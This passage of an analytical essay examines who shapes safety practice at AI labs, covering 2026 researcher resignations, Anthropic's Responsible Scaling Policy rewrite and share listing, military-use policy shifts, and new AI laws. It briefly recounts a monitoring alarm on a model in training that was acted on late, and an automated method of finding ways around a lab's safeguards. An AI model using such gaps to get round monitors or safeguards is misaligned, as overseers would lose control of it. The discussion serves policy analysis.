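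Later that month Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Sharma didn't mention any such decision, so the letter doesn't show that Sharma foresaw the withdrawal and argued against it unsuccessfully. The letter is so vague that it would have seemed prophetic whatever the company did next, which makes it nearly useless as evidence about who decides.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, gave a much clearer reason for resigning. She wrote in the New York Times that she was leaving over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, arguing that people had confided in it and that advertising could lead to manipulation. Anyone can check what OpenAI does about advertising. But her complaint was about how the company makes money, and it tells us little about how OpenAI tests its models.

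### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and his post soon had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He had worked there for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. Because he had a financial reason to wait, the timing is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though not that he was right. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, though he had criticised both companies.

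Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He was therefore making a forecast, rather than reacting to a lost argument about a particular test or launch. He added that private companies shouldn't make decisions about such powerful AI by themselves. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

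The company had not issued a response when The Next Web wrote about the case. Evan Hubinger, who stayed in his job, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI far smarter than people. The two men held similar views of the risk but made opposite choices about where to work, so a resignation doesn't imply that the person who left knew something worse than the people who stayed.

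Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had only just joined Anthropic. The resignation therefore probably didn't change the company's safety testing.

Coxon's effect on public debate was much greater. Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR and had planned to explain why at some point. Because of Coxon, he wrote his explanation that same week. Without the explanation, most people would have taken his departure for an ordinary change of job.

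It is harder to say whether Coxon influenced any leaders. By early October, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed him (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). But companies and executives were already asking in July for ways to slow AI development.

Timing alone can be badly misleading about whether a resignation changed anything. Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its safety and security committee the day after Coxon's post, but the appointment probably wasn't a response to it, since boards don't usually find and appoint a new member overnight. The appointment is more interesting as a sequel to Christiano's own departure. He left in 2021 as a researcher who had led OpenAI's alignment work, and returned with a vote on the committee that has final approval of safety decisions, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*,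 the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's long retelling of David Robinson's resignation essay.

### David Robinson and the safety reports

Robinson's resignation shows more about daily work because he had done some of it. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October he published his reasons in The Atlantic, in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

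Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that no single mistake could lead to disaster.

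Wallstreetcn relays an example from after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had already tightened its safeguards. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but didn't shut the model down, and a person stopped the run two and a half hours later. OpenAI's newer rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false. If that rule was already in force, staff took five times as long as it allows. Otherwise, the incident may have prompted OpenAI to write it.

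OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. A spokesperson also mentioned tighter security for research and testing, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. All of this was under way before Robinson left, so his departure can't have caused it.

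Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices" but said the company was sprinting from one launch to the next. If that pace leads well-meaning people to take too little care, bringing in well-meaning people from another lab wouldn't help much, which fits the interchangeability claim.

But Robinson also thought OpenAI lacked people with the right experience. According to Wallstreetcn, he had never met a colleague there who had practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. Such people work at airlines and power stations, and rival labs probably have few of them either. So on Robinson's account, the labs' current staff may be much alike, but a different kind of recruit could still make a lab safer. Leaders would have to decide to hire such recruits, and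 he thought the pressure to do so had to come from outside the companies.

Robinson's departure could affect written policy, because OpenAI had announced six weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework he had helped to draft. OpenAI also lost a good deal of institutional knowledge. Robinson described himself as one of the company's longest-serving employees after less than four years, and in an organisation that young, one departure can remove the last person who remembers why a test exists.

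He doesn't seem to have planned his exit far in advance, since on 10 September he was still advertising on X for an editor to work on safety transparency. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his exit and the dismissal of three safety researchers a few days before his essay appeared.

Unlike most people who leave, Robinson worked on something outsiders can inspect, so they can compare the safety reports he oversaw with later ones. If the later reports contain fewer embarrassing results while outside testers keep finding as many problems, OpenAI will have become less candid since he left.

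### Should careful people leave?

Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that he had been in a similar position, believing for years what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

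Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but he said it lacked time and people. He therefore has an interest in the matter, but LawZero is also somewhere a safety researcher who resigns could go.

He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. Benton described another. Many of the safety researchers he knows worry that if they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", but also that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

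Researchers who say "I have to stay, or somebody careless will get my job" are assuming that researchers are not interchangeable, at least for that job. Suppose a tester at Alder sees 100 strange results a year and investigates 60 of them. Staying protects nobody if the next person would also investigate 60. But if the next person would investigate only 20, leaving means 40 fewer investigations a year. If one strange result in 200 points to a real danger, Alder would then miss one extra danger every five years on average.

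Bengio's side also depends on researchers being hard to replace, but in skill rather than values. If Alder can fill every vacancy with an equally good engineer, a builder who quits doesn't slow it down. Quitting could then do good only through what the builder does next or says in public. So if researchers are interchangeable in both skill and values, they can't slow a lab by leaving or make it more careful by staying.

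The right choice also depends on the job. A careful person who builds models may slow the lab a little by leaving, but when a careful tester leaves, the only effect may be worse testing. Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for people like Coxon than for people like Robinson. Testers who leave would have to do enough good elsewhere to make up for the loss. If Alder's tester joined an outside evaluator, and four labs gave that evaluator access, prompting 15 extra investigations at each lab would add 60 investigations, compared with the 40 lost.

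Staff who are considering resigning probably overestimate how much worse their replacement would be. If new recruits come from the same pool as the present staff, they can't be less careful on average. The fear of a worse replacement is more reasonable at a lab that now attracts different recruits. Amodei's reported worry about people who come to Anthropic for the money suggests that this may be happening there.

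Each lab makes the same argument about its rivals, saying that if it stopped, a less responsible company would take the lead. Bengio rejects this outright. A researcher who also rejects the argument for companies, but uses it to justify staying at one, needs a reason why the two cases differ. One reason may be that researchers can see how their colleagues work, while companies mostly guess at their rivals' intentions.

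The number of people who leave at once also matters. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, and the board gave way within days. The safety researchers who left in 2024 went a few at a time, which gave leaders a less critical workforce and never put them under the same pressure. Careful staff who want to use resignation as a threat would do better to agree on their terms first and leave together than to leave one by one and rely on the public to apply the pressure.

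### The people nobody hears from

Hundreds of people leave the labs for every one who writes an essay about it, and the few who write tend to hold strong views. Suppose 150 researchers leave a lab in a year, 110 for money or a better job, 30 because of safety and ten for family reasons. If only five people explain their decision in public, and all five left because of safety, outsiders will hear only about safety, although it was the reason for just 30 of the 150 departures.

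Suppose that Birch is less careful than Alder but has hired few people who worry about safety. Five of them leave over safety, and none writes anything about it. Anyone who counted public resignations would conclude that Birch was the more careful lab. For the same reason, the number of worried people leaving OpenAI and Anthropic partly reflects how many those labs hired.

Departing staff can also have a financial reason not to say why they left. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. He announced it that spring without giving a reason and, when asked why, said "no comment". At the time, OpenAI was still using former employees' shares to discourage them from criticising it. Counts of departures from before OpenAI ended this practice may be accurate, but the reasons people gave, or didn't give, are much less reliable.

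Staying doesn't mean that someone is content. Coxon told Time, in an interview that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Others may stay because they think their lab is doing well, because their shares haven't vested, or because they are winning internal arguments that outsiders don't hear about.

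## Do competition, investors and law leave either group much choice?

If the race is as inevitable as many of Coxon's colleagues believed, rivals, investors and governments would determine most of a lab's safety practice. Leaders and staff could adjust only the rest, so it would hardly matter which group ran the lab.

If competition, investors and law leave leaders and research staff little choice, labs with very different leaders should change their safety practices in similar ways at about the same time. Such a pattern wouldn't prove that outside pressure was responsible, since labs also copy one another and learn the same facts at the same time. But its absence would be strong evidence against the idea.

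Competition makes caution more expensive but not impossible. Suppose that skipping the last month of tests is worth $100 million to any lab, either because it takes customers from careful rivals or because it avoids losing them to careless ones. The leader of Alder, one of the two invented labs, would give up to $80 million to finish the tests, and Birch's leader would give up to $60 million, so both labs skip them. Swapping the leaders wouldn't change either decision, and an outsider might conclude that leaders don't matter.

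If a new law added an expected fine of $30 million for skipping tests, finishing them would cost only $70 million more than skipping them. Alder would then finish its tests, and Birch still wouldn't. Swapping the leaders would now swap the labs' behaviour, although neither leader had changed. Strong pressure can therefore hide a difference between leaders that would show under weaker pressure.

### Money and safety in other industries

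Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, and executives hate to miss them. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared American firms that had met or barely beaten the forecasts with firms that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. The first group, which was the most likely to have strained to meet the forecasts, had injury rates roughly 5% to 15% higher. Those firms had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending. The difference in injury rates was smaller where unions were stronger.

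Some firms land just above a forecast by luck, so the comparison would understate the effect of straining to meet one. But the study also shows that executives had a choice, since other firms missed their forecasts.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw studied firms that were short of money. According to a summary in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021), they found that injury rates rose with a firm's debt and when its cash flow suffered a shock, and fell when cash flow got an unexpected boost. They also found that a rise of one standard deviation in injury rates reduced a firm's value by 6.1%. So injuries were bad for shareholders too, but a firm that needs cash this month may still put off repairs that would pay for themselves in three years.

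Nuclear power is the best counterexample. Around 2000, regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared the sold reactors with the rest, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors, and by some measures it improved.

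One likely reason is that many safety problems force a reactor to shut down, and it earns nothing until it restarts. The same federal regulator also kept inspecting both groups. The profit motive seems to do the most harm where carelessness loses a company little money. An AI lab can usually keep selling its existing models after a safety failure, so it may have less financial incentive to be safe than a reactor owner does.

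### What investors can do to Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, but its new shareholders can't easily remove its leaders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

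Anthropic employees get a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long newsletter commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. This gives staff unusual formal authority, though they can apparently use it only alongside the founders.

Anthropic's bills may put more pressure on it than its shareholders' votes do. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The company therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, which probably requires better models. But its leaders made those commitments, so some of the pressure on them comes from their own earlier decisions.

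Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But a month later, Anthropic slowed down on its own. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported Dario Amodei's announcement on 30 November that the company had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, and dozens had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

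The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors like caution, especially since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But investors plainly didn't punish the company, so its leaders had more freedom to be cautious than people who call the race inevitable would expect. It's unclear whether they have enough freedom to delay for six months.

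### Four companies relax their military bans

The clearest case of labs moving together concerns military work. Within 13 months, four companies with different leaders loosened rules against it.

| Company | Date | What it changed | Limits it kept at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses | No using its models to develop weapons or harm people |
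| Anthropic | June 2024 | Let selected government agencies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis | No weapons design, censorship, disinformation or malicious hacking |
| Meta | November 2024 | Let American national security agencies and their contractors use its Llama models | Military ban stayed for other users |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | A general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |

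In July 2025 the Pentagon gave work to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept later sued for records of these dealings, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the military and all four companies.

The shared-pressure view explains this well. The companies faced the same large customer and the same argument that democracies must stay ahead of China. Google's leaders used that argument when they dropped their pledge, and Demis Hassabis co-signed the announcement. The leaders of four companies are unlikely to have changed their minds independently. Imitation probably helped too, because once OpenAI had moved, the others could follow with less embarrassment.

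However, the companies did not all make the same choice. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons when the government wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, saying that it too had ruled out mass domestic surveillance and that people would remain responsible for the use of force.

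In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

So Anthropic conceded a lot under pressure in 2024 but refused to concede more in 2026, when the threat was much greater. The refusal was costly, but the company could afford it, as its stock market listing nine months later showed. A lab that got most of its revenue from the Pentagon might have given in, whatever its leaders believed.

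### Anthropic rewrites its safety policy

Anthropic also cited competition to explain the biggest change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it on 24 February 2026.

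| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or release it | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations |
| Existing protections against misuse and theft | Required | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
| Protection against theft by foreign states | Required before AI could dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
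| Public reporting | Summaries of safety assessments when it released a model | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, plus a list of safety goals |
| What ordinary staff could read | Summaries | Full, unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, it will hold back as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every rival with a highly capable model can make that argument, Anthropic will hold back until it matches their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, when competitive pressure would be strongest.

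#### The company's reasons

Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

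Williams and Freund mention another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

These reasons fit the shared-pressure view very closely, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their own pledges to pause. But a company would probably blame its rivals whatever its reason for dropping an inconvenient promise. Anthropic also concedes in the new policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Its leaders changed the policy because they expected to face this pressure, and more stubborn leaders might have waited to see whether it came.

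#### What critics made of it

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. After studying the new policy, they warmed to it because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still objected that Anthropic chooses its own goals, judges its own progress, and must get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

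They also pointed out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Many people had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them.

Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He saw the rewrite as abandoning many earlier commitments, which in his view raised the question of whether people can trust the company. He noted that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, had not worked at Anthropic when it made those commitments. This slightly supports the top-down claim, because new senior people can more easily abandon commitments they never made.

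It is less clear how much the rewrite changed safety practice, as opposed to promises. Existing protections stayed in place, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. In April, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended the new version to clarify that it could still pause whenever it thought fit and to give the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. It used that freedom to pause in November. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also met one of its published goals almost three months early by building an automated method of finding ways around its own safeguards.

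### What the laws require

If competition is the problem, the obvious remedy is a law that applies to every lab. Four laws already apply to frontier labs or will soon take effect.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
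| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents |

All four put their main duties on the company, so they affect leaders first. California can now fine a lab whose chief executive ignores the lab's own framework, where before the lab risked only bad publicity. However, leaders still write the framework and can revise it, so the threat of a fine also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic sets out its legal duties in a separate document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

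The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate of sales. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, which a leader impatient to launch might fear more.

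The law helps staff mainly by protecting them when they report dangers and by giving them new people to report to. SB 53 forbids labs to punish employees who report catastrophic dangers, and large labs must provide an anonymous way to report them internally. Large labs must also pass these reports to senior officers and directors at least quarterly, which makes it harder for managers to bury a warning, as managers did at BP's Texas City refinery. But this protection covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing such risks. An engineer who builds models and notices a danger has to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and a dangerous model may be legal.

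The EU's general whistleblower rules now cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. Illinois's auditors could also help staff. If a manager ignores a skipped procedure, an auditor may want to hear about it from the tester, so leaders who expect an audit have a reason to listen to the tester first.

#### Making executives personally liable

The law can also impose duties on individual executives. In 2009 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in *Gantler v. Stephens* that executives who don't sit on the board owe shareholders the same duties of loyalty and care as directors. This made it easier for shareholders to sue a finance or compliance chief who had neglected a serious risk.

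Shen and colleagues used the ruling as a natural experiment. They matched workplaces of firms incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces of firms incorporated elsewhere, and followed both groups from 2006 to 2011. The two groups' injury rates had moved in parallel before the ruling. Afterwards, the rate at the Delaware firms fell by 0.636 injuries per 100 full-time workers relative to the others, or 7.84% of the average. Severe injuries, which led to at least a day off work or a change of duties, fell by 0.615, or 10.51%.

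Nearly all the improvement was therefore in severe injuries. That makes the result more believable, because firms that only wanted better-looking records would have found it easier to hide minor injuries. The effect was larger at firms where no executive responsible for risk sat on the board, which is where the ruling changed the most. It was smaller at firms already short of money, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's findings.

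The workers and most of the chief executives presumably stayed the same, so an outside rule made these workplaces safer by changing the incentives of people just below the top. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, so the ruling covers its executives too. But executives owe these duties to shareholders, who can sue over harm to the company more easily than over harm to everyone else. A lab also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Anthropic warns in its filing, in a passage Nolan quotes, that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

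### Why labs in the same market still differ

Shared pressure can explain why every lab becomes less careful without explaining why some remain more careful than others. Suppose Alder finishes its tests nine times in ten and Birch five times in ten, and competition lowers those rates to seven and three. The top-down claim is about the gap between the labs, which is still four in ten even though competition has changed both labs a great deal.

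Anthropic and xAI sell similar products and compete for the same chips, yet their grades on the Future of Life Institute's safety index are far apart. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report when its rivals were publishing theirs, so competition didn't require it to skip the report.

Labs in the same market still face different pressures, so leaders and staff may not be responsible for every difference in safety practice between them. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling models. A lab that sells mainly to businesses may lose more from an unreliable model than one whose users want entertainment. New leaders would face the same pressures, at least until they changed what the company sold.

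Competition can also push labs towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, researchers influence even labs they never join. But he is describing his own strategy, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company trying to set an example from the front speeds up the race for everyone.

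Leaders can also try to change the rules of the competition. In his essay, Amodei proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. He also wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, Nolan reports. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Comparing 14 days with 60 gives a rough idea of how much caution its leaders think is practical without a law that also binds their rivals.
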